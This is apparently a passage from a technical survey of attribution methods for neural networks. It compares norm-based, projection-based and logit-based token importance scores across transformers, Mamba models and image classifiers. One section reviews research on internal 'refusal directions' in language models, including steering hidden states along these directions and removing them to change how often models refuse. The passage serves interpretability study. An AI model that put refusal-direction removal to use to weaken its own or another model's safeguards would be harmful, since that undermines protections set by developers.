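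ALTI's advantage over the L2 norm did not fully carry over to Mamba models, which process text through a running state instead of attention. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) computed contribution vectors for these models and reduced the same vectors to scores with both methods. In one task, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so the correct source of every output token was known. For Mamba-2, the L2 norm reached an average precision of 0.86 and ALTI reached 0.71. For the older Mamba-1, ALTI scored higher, at 0.47 against 0.41. On word alignment in translation, the L2 norm had the lower error rate in 10 of 12 settings.

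Copying and alignment tests measure where information came from, while deletion tests measure what a label depended on. Norms seem better suited to finding where information came from. But the models differed as well as the tests, so the comparison doesn't show why the order changed.

### NormGrad and class sensitivity

Norms have a similar weakness in image classifiers, even when the gradient starts from one chosen class. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, wanted to find the parts of an image that matter for training. In a simple convolutional layer, the gradient of the weights is a sum over locations of matrices g xᵀ, where g and x are again the gradient and the activations at a location. Each entry of the matrix is a product g_i x_j, so the sum of the squared entries is ‖g‖²‖x‖², and the Frobenius norm is

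‖g xᵀ‖_F = ‖g‖ ‖x‖

Reversing the sign of g leaves this score unchanged. NormGrad therefore produces the same heatmap whether the aim is to make the model better or worse at recognising the image. In a photo of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the target, it highlighted both animals because the cat contributed positively to the gradient and the dog negatively.

In networks that average over the whole image after their convolutional layers, Grad-CAM's score equals NormGrad's score times the cosine of the angle between g and x, with negative cosines set to zero. The two heatmaps therefore differ only because NormGrad ignores the angle.

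In their 2020 paper, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to make the method more selective with a variant they call "selective NormGrad", which applies the positive filter to the entrywise products of g and x before taking the norm. The filter discards negative products instead of counting them against the positive ones, so a location with a negative total can score higher than one with a positive total. For example, a location with the products (3, −9) scores 3, while one with (2, 0) scores 2.

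They also proposed a measure of class sensitivity. For 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, they computed the rank correlation between the heatmaps for the classes the model predicted to be most and least likely. The least likely class is not in the image, so they argued that its heatmap should be uninformative and the correlation close to zero.

Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which change how signals travel back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap for both classes, with correlations close to 1 at every layer. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, a variant built to separate classes, had correlations closest to zero. Methods that sum over channels had negative correlations. In one example, where the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider, selective NormGrad's two heatmaps were highly correlated despite the filter.

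A correlation of zero is a debatable ideal for signed scores. If the corgi's face is evidence against a spider, the two heatmaps should have opposite signs there, and Rebuffi and colleagues themselves attribute the negative correlations to opposing relationships the network has learned. A correlation near 1 is harder to defend, because the heatmap then hardly depends on which class is being explained.

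A small training step towards the chosen class, taken before computing the heatmap, weakened the correlations for nearly all methods. This step requires one more forward and backward pass.

The same paper reports results on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point of a heatmap falls on an object of the chosen class. The table gives each method's accuracy on ResNet-50, in per cent, at the method's best layer. The difficult images contain a small target and at least one object of another class.

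| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Products of gradient and activation, summed | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| The same products, positive filter and norm | 87.4 | 77.0 |
| NormGrad without the filter | 84.6 | 72.2 |
| Gradient alone, maximum absolute value | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Gradient alone, summed | 80.0 | 62.9 |

The sum does better than the norm-based methods when the entries are products of gradient and activation, but worse than the maximum absolute value when the entries are gradients alone. Each product estimates a channel's signed effect on the output, so adding the products gives a meaningful total. Adding raw gradients treats every channel as equally active. No reduction is therefore best for every influence map. The pointing game scores heatmaps on whether they locate the object, which is a fair test only if the model relied on the object.

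### Long vectors with little content

In language models, the first token often has an extreme norm although it contributes little meaning. It is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention without having the content to justify it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch as the defining property. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that in 99 per cent of the heads of Llama 3 8B, the first token received more than 30 per cent of the attention, averaged over positions.

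The first token's rank by norm depends on which vector is measured. From the early layers on, its hidden state is much longer than those of other tokens. Its keys (the vectors that determine how much attention a token gets) and its values (the vectors that attention passes on) are much shorter. Gu and colleagues attribute the attention it receives to the direction of its keys, which form small angles with the other tokens' queries. The first token would therefore rank at the top by attention weight or hidden-state norm and near the bottom by value norm.

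The model does not seem to need the long hidden state to work. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 from which the researchers removed layer normalisation. In the medium-sized model, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500, while with normalisation it grew to about 3,600.

Some researchers leave the first token out. *ADAG* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B, most of the attribution for neurons in later layers goes to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and excludes that token from its input profiles. This is reasonable when the goal is to explain why two prompts led to different outputs. The first token cannot receive information from later ones, so if it is always the same marker, its keys and values are the same for every prompt, and only the attention it receives can vary. But leaving out the first token does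 not remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents others that form in middle layers, some more than a thousand tokens into the text.

A sink with a short value vector can still affect a model's accuracy. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, audio and text, and concluded that "low norm does not imply irrelevance". They removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing one head that gave about 76 per cent of its attention to the sink improved accuracy by 1.4 per cent, while removing another that gave it about 78 per cent reduced accuracy by 3.9 per cent. Setting the largest entry of the sink's keys to zero lowered accuracy on a video question-answering test from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent.

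This is compatible with the earlier result that a short contribution vector cannot move any logit far, because that bound covers only one direct contribution to one state. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value vector as a bias that attention adds at almost every position, so small contributions in the same direction can add up. The keys also affect the output by drawing attention away from other tokens, an effect that a contribution vector computed with frozen attention weights leaves out.

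Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, tested whether long vectors carry the evidence for a class. They compared VMamba and MambaOut, two image classifiers with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (81.3 and 81.5 per cent). Both average the final vectors of all image regions before classifying, so each region's vector is essentially its contribution to the average. In MambaOut the longest vectors lay on the main object, but in VMamba they lay mostly in the background.

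The researchers then classified images using only the regions with the longest vectors. MambaOut's accuracy was highest with the top 5 per cent of regions and fell as they added more, while VMamba's rose. They also rescaled every vector to length one, which leaves only its direction, and classified each region separately. Average accuracy was 52.5 per cent for VMamba and 31.5 per cent for MambaOut. In a related test on image segmentation, removing the lengths lowered VMamba's score from 47.9 to 47.5 and MambaOut's from 47.1 to 41.5.

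Ranking by norm would therefore highlight useful evidence in MambaOut but mostly background in VMamba, and this difference does not show in the models' accuracy. Rescaling the vectors to length one takes little compute and is a way to check which case applies before treating a norm as a measure of importance.

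## Scores based on projection onto a direction

A projection-based score measures only the part of an input's influence that lies along a chosen direction v. This direction can be the unembedding vector of one output token, a direction computed from the model's whole prediction, or a direction inside the network that researchers associate with a behaviour such as refusing a request. Projecting a token's Jacobian J_t onto v reduces it from a matrix to the row vector v^T J_t, called a vector-Jacobian product.

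### One backward pass for every token

To compute v^T J_t, software holds v constant and differentiates the scalar v · y with respect to the embeddings. The backward pass starts with v^T at the output and multiplies it by each layer's derivatives in turn, from the last layer down to the embeddings. At each step it stores one row vector per position rather than a full matrix. Computation in the upper layers is shared across tokens, so a single pass gives v^T J_t for all of them. Computing the full J_t takes a separate pass for each entry of y.

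In one example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The backward pass is this fast partly because it doesn't need to compute derivatives for the model's own parameters.

The score for each token t is ‖v^T J_t‖. Doubling the length of v doubles every score, so only the direction of v affects the ranking.

### Three choices of v

Liu and colleagues call their scores Jacobian Scopes and propose three.

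| Score | Direction v | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | w, the target token's unembedding vector | The target's logit |
| Temperature Scope | y/‖y‖, the direction of the hidden state | How peaked the prediction is |
| Fisher Scope | u_1, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive | The whole prediction |

Semantic Scope suits questions about one word. In an example with Llama 3.2 1B, the token "Columbia" had the most influence on the logit of "liberal" as a description of a person, and "the South" had the most influence on the logit of "conservative".

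Temperature Scope starts by splitting y into its length β and its direction. The logits are then β times a pattern that depends only on the direction. If the pattern stays fixed, a larger β makes the prediction more peaked. Its entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −β V

where V is the variance of the pattern under the predicted probabilities. The factor −βV is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by their effect on β also ranks them by their effect on entropy. This holds only while the pattern is fixed, and changing a real token usually alters the pattern too.

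Liu and colleagues take y after the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Oddly, Temperature Scope depends on these weights being unequal. If they were all equal, y would have practically the same length for every prompt, and the score would be close to zero for every token.

The paper recommends Temperature Scope for forecasting number series, where about 20 numerical tokens can be plausible continuations. Semantic Scope can use only one of them, such as "84". On a chaotic series, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. These examples are illustrations, and the paper's deletion tests use only ordinary text.

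### Deriving the Fisher direction

A prediction is a probability distribution p over the vocabulary. To find the tokens that influence all of it, we need a measure of how far a changed distribution q is from p. Liu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The derivation takes six steps.

1. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The original input is therefore a minimum, and the gradient there is zero. A score based on first derivatives would be zero for every token, so we have to look at the second-order term.
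2. Suppose a nudge changes the logit of output i by Δ_i. Then q_i is p_i e^(Δ_i) divided by Σ p_j e^(Δ_j), and the divergence becomes log Σ p_j e^(Δ_j) − Σ p_j Δ_j. For small changes, the first term is the mean of Δ under p plus half its variance. The mean cancels against the second term, leaving KL ≈ ½ Var(Δ). (Raising every logit by the same amount has no variance and leaves the prediction as it was.)
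3. A shift δy in the hidden state changes logit i by w_i · δy. The variance is then δy^T F δy, where F = W^T (diag(p) − p p^T) W is the Fisher information matrix and diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal.
4. A nudge δ to the embedding of token t shifts y by about J_t δ, so KL ≈ ½ δ^T J_t^T F J_t δ. The curvature of the network would normally add another second-order term, but that term contains the gradient of the divergence as a factor, and the gradient is zero.
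5. Averaged over nudges of a fixed small length in random directions, the divergence is proportional to the trace of J_t^T F J_t, the sum of its diagonal entries. This equals λ_1 ‖u_1^T J_t‖² + λ_2 ‖u_2^T J_t‖² + …, where u_1, u_2, … are the eigenvectors of F and λ_1, λ_2, … are its eigenvalues, from the largest down.
6. Fisher Scope keeps the first term. The eigenvalue λ_1 is the same for every token, so dropping it and taking the square root leaves the ranking by ‖u_1^T J_t‖.

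We can compute F directly from the probabilities and the unembedding vectors, so the network still needs only one backward pass.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, reach the same matrix while tracking how untrusted text affects a model's output. They swap p and q in the divergence, which gives the same second-order term, and prove that the approximation error is at most ⅔ ‖Δ‖³. The proof checker Lean has verified their proof.

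The direction u_1 has a simpler description. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, notes that F is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. So u_1 is the direction along which the unembedding vectors of the likely tokens differ most. If only two tokens are possible, with unembedding vectors w and w' and probabilities p and 1 − p, then

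F = p(1 − p)(w − w')(w − w')^T

and u_1 points along w − w'. For the earlier example with w = (1, 0) and w' = (0.9, −0.4), this gives u_1 = (0.24, 0.97), about 76 degrees away from w. Semantic Scope and Fisher Scope would therefore project the same Jacobians onto very different directions.

The direction also changes with the prediction. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) cautions that the leading eigenvectors are important for the current prediction but not necessarily in general.

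### What one eigenvector leaves out

On LAMBADA passages with Llama 3.2 1B, λ_1 made up only about 37 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, and the first ten eigenvalues made up about 65 per cent. These figures depend only on F, and a particular token may act mostly along eigenvectors other than u_1. Suppose λ_1 = 3 and λ_2 = 2, and ‖u_1^T J_t‖ and ‖u_2^T J_t‖ are 1 and 3 for one token and 2 and 0 for another. The full sums are then 21 and 12, but Fisher Scope ranks the second token first.

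This seems to matter little in the deletion test. Liu and colleagues increased the number of eigenvectors to 256, which improved the result only slightly and took 256 backward passes.

Scores that use every eigenvector can still rank tokens differently. Štorek and colleagues define one score as the trace of the matrix M = J_t^T F J_t and another as ½ log det(I + τM), where τ is the size of the nudges. If M has eigenvalues 9 and 0 for one token and 4 and 4 for another, the trace ranks the first token higher, by 9 to 8. With τ = 1, the determinant score ranks the second higher, by 1.61 to 1.15, because the logarithm makes each further increase in an eigenvalue count for less.

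Picozzi raises the more basic problem that the coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary, since a model with different coordinates can behave identically. For example, we could double the first entry of y and halve the first entry of every unembedding vector without changing any logit. The Semantic Scope and full trace scores would stay the same, but the Fisher and Temperature rankings could change, because u_1 and y/‖y‖ depend on lengths and angles in the space of hidden states.

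### None of these scores has a sign

All three Scopes take a norm as their last step, including the one that uses a target. That Scope's score, ‖w^T J_t‖, is the largest rise in the target's logit that a small nudge to the token can cause, and the opposite nudge causes an equally large fall. Replacing w with −w leaves every score unchanged.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a prompt styled as an instruction to the model, the token with the most influence on the logit of "truthful" was "deceive", and for "nice" it was "argue". A reader can guess from the instruction how these words relate, but because the scores are norms, they would be the same whether "deceive" had raised the logit of "truthful" or lowered it. Liu and colleagues also write that Semantic Scope highlights only inputs that increase the logit of "84" in their number series, but a norm cannot show whether an input increases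 or decreases a logit.

The same backward pass could give a signed score. Taking the dot product of w^T J_t with the embedding x_t, instead of the norm of w^T J_t, gives gradient times input with almost no extra computation. The benchmark doesn't include this version. Its Input × Gradient and integrated gradients baselines also end in norms, so its results compare only unsigned scores.

### Results of the deletion tests

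Liu and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage. In IWSLT2017, a collection of translated talks, the model reads a German text and most of its English translation, then predicts the translation's last token. The table shows three of the 12 model-dataset pairs, with zero vectors as the filler. More negative values are better.

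| Tokens removed according to | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

In 10 of the 12 settings, the best Scope for that setting beat the best baseline by a statistically significant margin when the two were compared passage by passage. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients beat the best Scope on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

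Many of the ten winning margins are small, and they range from 0.029 to 0.162. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, replacing random choice with Input × Gradient improves the result by 1.02, and switching to Fisher Scope adds only 0.04. With 1,000 passages, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Picking the best of three Scopes and the best of two gradient baselines also slightly favours the Scopes, especially since the researchers used the same passages to pick the methods and to compare them.

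The Gemma exception may be due as much to the filler as to the methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3's mixture of local and global attention could explain it, but one of the Scope methods performed best on the same task with the smaller Gemma-3 1B. When they used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, Temperature Scope moved from last to first among the five attribution methods on Gemma-3 4B, scoring −0.48 against −0.43 for the best baseline. On Gemma-3 1B, the padding tokens removed nearly all differences between the attribution methods.

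The comparison between Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope is the most informative for choosing a reduction, because both project the same Jacobians onto a direction v and take the norm, and they differ only in v. With zero vectors as the filler, Fisher Scope had the better average in all 12 settings, by 0.01 to 0.14. Temperature Scope did better than Semantic Scope in eight settings, tied in one and did worse in three translation settings.

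### Why scores without a target do well

These results are surprising because the deletion test measures the log-probability of the correct next token. Semantic Scope uses that token's unembedding vector, while Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope use no information about which token is correct.

Liu and colleagues propose that the context tokens that move the whole prediction are also the ones the likely outputs depend on most. The covariance form of F makes this plausible. If the correct token is among the likely ones, its unembedding vector helps determine u_1. When only two tokens are possible, u_1 is exactly the direction in which the correct token's log-probability changes fastest, because that log-probability also depends on the other token's logit. Semantic Scope uses only the target's logit. Fisher Scope's scores may therefore contain more information about the measured quantity than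 Semantic Scope's, even though Fisher Scope uses no target.

A less favorable explanation is that removing any highly influential token damages the prediction. The hidden state moves far from its usual value, the model no longer represents the text well, and the correct word becomes less probable, along with other sensible continuations. Any good measure of overall influence would then score well on the deletion test, even if that influence had little to do with the correct word.

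Both explanations fit the published results, but several experiments could separate them:

- **Measure a second output.** In *DePass*, for the prompt "The capital of France is", the token "France" contributes 5.06 to the logit of "Paris" but 1.80 to the logit of "known", and falls from second place to third. Fisher Scope gives one ranking for both. If general damage explains its success, removing its top tokens should lower both log-probabilities by similar amounts. If Liu and colleagues are right, it should do well for likely outputs and lose to target-specific scores for unlikely ones.
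- **Replace tokens with sensible words.** Putting "Italy" in place of "France" changes the answer but leaves a normal sentence. Damage from broken text should mostly disappear, while the effect of the lost information should remain.
- **Project onto random directions.** The benchmark includes random tokens but no random v. If random directions did as well as u_1, the choice of direction could not explain the result.

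I would expect the first experiment to be the most useful, since it tests directly whether a ranking is specific to an output.

Picozzi distinguished a feature's total effect on a network's output from its effect on a particular output token. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and set active features of the model Pythia-410M to zero in 303 trials. A score computed from the Fisher matrix predicted the total change in the output with a rank correlation of 0.997. To predict how much of the change fell on one selected token, he also needed that token's gradient, which gave a rank correlation of 0.935. The same distinction probably applies to input tokens.

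*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses second derivatives and KL divergence, but keeps the target token in its score throughout.

### Directions inside the network

The direction v can also come from a middle layer. If it represents some property, we can ask which input tokens moved the hidden state along it. *DePass* does this by taking the dot product of v with each token's contribution to the hidden state h at some layer and position. As with logits, the scores are signed and add up to the total, which here is v · h.

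Projecting influence onto a direction separates the place where a property shows up from the token that caused it. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, a sparse-autoencoder feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". The preceding word "climate" contributed 16.5 to that activation, and "change" contributed 0.6. The same feature was active at the word "environmental", 20 tokens later, where "climate" contributed 9.4 and "environmental" contributed −0.7.

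The paper tests the idea with directions for truthfulness. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell truthful from untruthful prompts by their hidden states. They then gave models a question and false information, and compared two ways of removing tokens. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful to the probes. DePass removes the same number of tokens, but chooses the input tokens that contributed most to the untruthful signal in those hidden states. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

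| Model and dataset | Question only | With false information | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 83.6 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the exceptions being both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. Both methods removed the same number of tokens, so this is a fair comparison of how well they locate misleading tokens. The result is good evidence that projecting contributions finds misleading input, at least when the false statement is short and explicit.

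The scores still depend on how DePass divides the output of the feed-forward layers among tokens. For each neuron, it applies a softmax to the tokens' contributions to the neuron's activation, which turns them into shares of the neuron's output. Every share is positive, so even a token that lowered the activation receives part of the output. DePass presents this rule as a heuristic and justifies it by its results. On a set of factual prompts, removing the top 10 per cent of tokens changed the probability of the answer by 80.8 per cent with the softmax rule and by 64.8 and 59.4 per cent with two alternatives.

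### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) find such a direction by recording hidden states at a fixed position for 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They average each group's hidden states and subtract one average from the other. With this difference as v, the DePass scores would show how much each token of a prompt pushed the model towards refusal.

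Projecting onto a token's unembedding vector gives that token's logit by construction, but the meaning of an internal direction is a hypothesis. Any score based on an internal direction assumes that the researcher has found the right direction, at the right place in the model, and has labeled it correctly.

The score depends heavily on the position at which the hidden state is measured. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words shift the hidden state along a direction linked to refusal. At the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, the shift had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal, on prompts and words not used to find the direction. At the position of the word itself, the hidden state barely predicted refusal, with a correlation of about 0.2.

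In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they examined most closely, late feed-forward layers produced 73 per cent of the shift at the end of the prompt, and direct attention to the word produced 1 per cent. A decomposition that followed only attention would attribute almost none of the shift to the word. DePass would attribute some of it to the word, but the amount would depend heavily on the softmax rule.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that the direction itself mattered. In each of eight models, it predicted changes in refusal better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions. Pushing hidden states along the direction raised refusal, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it. Both effects were larger than those of random directions, even when the researchers matched the pushes for overall effect on the model's predictions. The tests of the Jacobian Scopes lack this kind of control.

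A single direction may still be too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself were about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B. A contribution entirely along one of these two directions would score about 26 per cent of its length on the other, so a token could rank high for one kind of refusal and low for the other.

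Steering experiments do not show which direction to use for scoring tokens. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 directions to the hidden state made the model refuse more, with nearly the same side effects on harmless prompts. But when they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in several other categories. Two directions can therefore cause refusal equally well but give different rankings of the tokens that led to a particular refusal.

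The choice of zero point is another assumption. The token scores add up to v · h, which need not be zero for harmless prompts. If harmless prompts average 20 and the prompt under study reaches 26, the scores add up to 26, although only 6 of that distinguishes it from an average harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the hidden state for a matched prompt that contains a neutral word.

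Finally, the name of a direction can be wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separated questions the model declined to answer from others. The ten output tokens that the direction favoured most were all versions of "as", a common first word of the model's refusals. A high score along this direction identifies input that made the model likely to begin its answer with "as", so labelling the direction as the model's knowledge of its own limits would greatly overstate the finding.

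## Scores for one output, or for one output against another

A model's output layer already has a labelled direction for every output, whereas a researcher has to find and label an internal direction. A class-specific score measures how much an input raised or lowered the logit of one output, such as a label or a token. A contrastive score measures how much the input changed the difference between two logits.

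### Through the classification head

The classification head of a BERT classifier takes the final hidden state of a special token as input. Its pooling layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and applies a tanh activation, and its output layer then computes one logit per label. Because tanh is nonlinear, projecting the hidden state onto a fixed direction does not give a label's logit exactly.

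DecompX treats the head like the feed-forward layers. Suppose one entry of the pooling layer receives 3 from token A and −1 from token B, for a total of 2. The tanh of 2 is 0.964, or 0.482 times the input, so DecompX multiplies both portions by 0.482. A's portion becomes 1.446 and B's becomes −0.482, which add up to 0.964. The output layer takes weighted sums of such entries, and DecompX applies the same weights to each token's portions. Every token ends up with one signed number per label, and the numbers for a label add up to its logit.

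The signs depend partly on how the method divides the biases among the tokens. When Modarressi and colleagues left the biases out, the deletion results hardly changed, and in one example the order of the tokens stayed the same. But the zero point moved, so the signs of some tokens' scores can flip. A score close to zero is therefore weak evidence of whether a token counted for or against a label.

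To test the head's effect, the researchers removed it and scored each token by the norm of its final contribution vector, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The table shows the AOPC (higher is better) for versions of BERT trained on four datasets: film reviews, MNLI (whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or does neither), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech). The filler is a mask token, and the output score is the predicted label's probability.

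| | Film reviews | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Same vectors, norm instead of head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |

DecompX beats every baseline on every dataset, but the baselines differ from it in more than the reduction. ALTI and GlobEnc, for example, also leave out most of the feed-forward layers' effect and combine layers by rollout. The first two rows give a cleaner comparison of reductions. On all four datasets, replacing the head with a norm worsens the result by 0.07 to 0.34, which is more than leaving out the feed-forward layers does.

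The version with the norm scores below ALTI on film reviews and HateXplain, so DecompX's lead over ALTI on these two datasets depends on the head. On MNLI and QNLI, the contribution vectors beat ALTI even with a norm.

The drop probably occurs because a norm gives a high rank to tokens that count strongly against the predicted label, and masking those tokens raises the label's probability. But the swap removes both the sign and the label's direction. Ranking tokens by the absolute values of DecompX's scores would show how much of the drop comes from losing the sign alone.

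Tests that remove low-ranked tokens also support the signed scores. When the researchers masked the lowest-ranked tokens on HateXplain, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.035 with DecompX's ranking and 0.135 with ALTI's. On film reviews, keeping only the 10 per cent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 2.6 points, from 92.9 per cent. Keeping the top 10 per cent from the best gradient method reduced it by 15.6 points.

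In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) reran DecompX on BERT and included a random ranking. DecompX scored 0.574 on film reviews, 0.585 on MNLI and 0.460 on QNLI, while the random ranking scored 0.245, 0.361 and 0.273. The norm's 0.288 on film reviews comes from a separate setup, but the random ranking's 0.245 suggests that it is not much better than chance.

They also tried a task in which BERT rates how similar two sentences are. Since the model has no classification head, they reduced the DecompX vectors with a norm, and this did slightly worse than ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings. But a similarity model does have an output layer, so they could probably have passed the vectors through it.

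A score computed without the classification head can miss which label a word supports. In one MNLI example, the correct label was entailment, and both GlobEnc and ALTI gave some importance to the words "or bolted". DecompX gave those words little importance for entailment but more for contradiction. A developer who read the GlobEnc or ALTI scores as reasons for the prediction would have included words that mattered mainly for a label the model did not predict.

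### Logit contributions in language models

In a language model, the logit is simply the dot product of w with the final hidden state, so the harder part is tracing that state back to the input. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use the fact that each layer adds its output to a running total. The final hidden state is therefore the last token's embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. Their method, ALTI-Logit, has three steps:

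1. At each layer, take the vector that attention brings from position j to the last position, and compute its dot product with w. This is how much position j changes the logit at that layer.
2. Divide this change among the input tokens, because the hidden state at position j already mixes information from several of them. The shares come from ALTI, combined over the layers below.
3. Add up each input token's portions over all layers.

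In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

These scores add up to what the attention blocks contributed directly to the logit, whereas the scores from DecompX and *DePass* add up to the whole logit. The researchers analyse the feed-forward blocks separately and do not credit their output to any token. This could leave out a lot, because in the refusal experiments of Zhang and colleagues, late feed-forward layers produced most of the shift at the end of the prompt.

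ALTI-Logit originally covered models such as GPT-2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends it to the Llama family, which uses different forms of attention and normalisation.

Ferrando and colleagues compared reductions of similar vectors in a German-to-English translation model. They applied each method to the attention through which the model reads its source sentence, and checked whether it matched English words to the right German words. In the best layer, the error rate was 41.4 per cent with norms, 38.8 per cent with ALTI's distance to the output and 26.0 per cent with contributions to the logit of the English word. Raw attention weights gave 48.6 per cent.

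Another advantage of the logit, besides its sign, is that the researchers could choose the word in the reference translation as the target even when the model scored another word higher. Norms and distances don't let them choose a target word.

However, logit scores did not help in the Mamba models that Pitorro and Treviso studied. In the copying task, ALTI-Logit had an average precision of 0.70 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.86 for the L2 norm. On translation, its alignment error ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, while the norm's ranged from 0.35 to 0.52. But ALTI-Logit combined all layers, whereas the norm used the best single layer, so the reduction may not be the main cause of the gap.

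### Logit, log-probability and probability

Even a single target token has three natural quantities to explain: its logit, log-probability and probability. For a given prompt, all three rank the possible outputs in the same order, but they can rank the inputs differently by influence.

Let z_i be the logit of output i and p_i its probability. The softmax function gives log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j e^(z_j). Differentiating with respect to an input embedding gives

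∇ log p_i = ∇z_i − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

∇p_i = p_i ∇ log p_i

The first equation subtracts the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. An input that raises every logit by the same amount therefore raises the logit of i but does not change its log-probability.

In the space of hidden states, the direction for the logit is w_i. For the log-probability it is w_i minus the weighted average of all the unembedding vectors. That average includes w_i itself, and taking it out leaves

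(1 − p_i)(w_i − r_i)

where r_i is the weighted average over the other outputs only. The log-probability thus compares the target with a mixture of its alternatives. If only two outputs are possible, the direction is w − w', which in the earlier three-token example gave a different order from the target's logit alone.

The second equation adds only the factor p_i, which is the same positive number for every input token. This factor scales all the gradients' norms, or their dot products with the embeddings, by the same amount. At a single point, probability and log-probability therefore rank the inputs identically.

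Scores for one output and scores for one output against another ranked inputs very differently in an experiment from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). Nguyen used integrated gradients to rank the prompt tokens for 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, changing only the quantity to explain. The experiment used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

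| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Agreement is lowest between the probability and the log-probability, even though their gradients are proportional at every point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, and p_i changes along that path. The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by p_i, so its average gives more weight than the log-probability's average does to points where the output is already likely.

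Suppose the path has only two points, and the target's probability is 0.01 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The table gives the dot product of each token's embedding with the gradient of the log-probability, followed by the resulting scores.

| | First point | Second point | Score for log-probability | Score for probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
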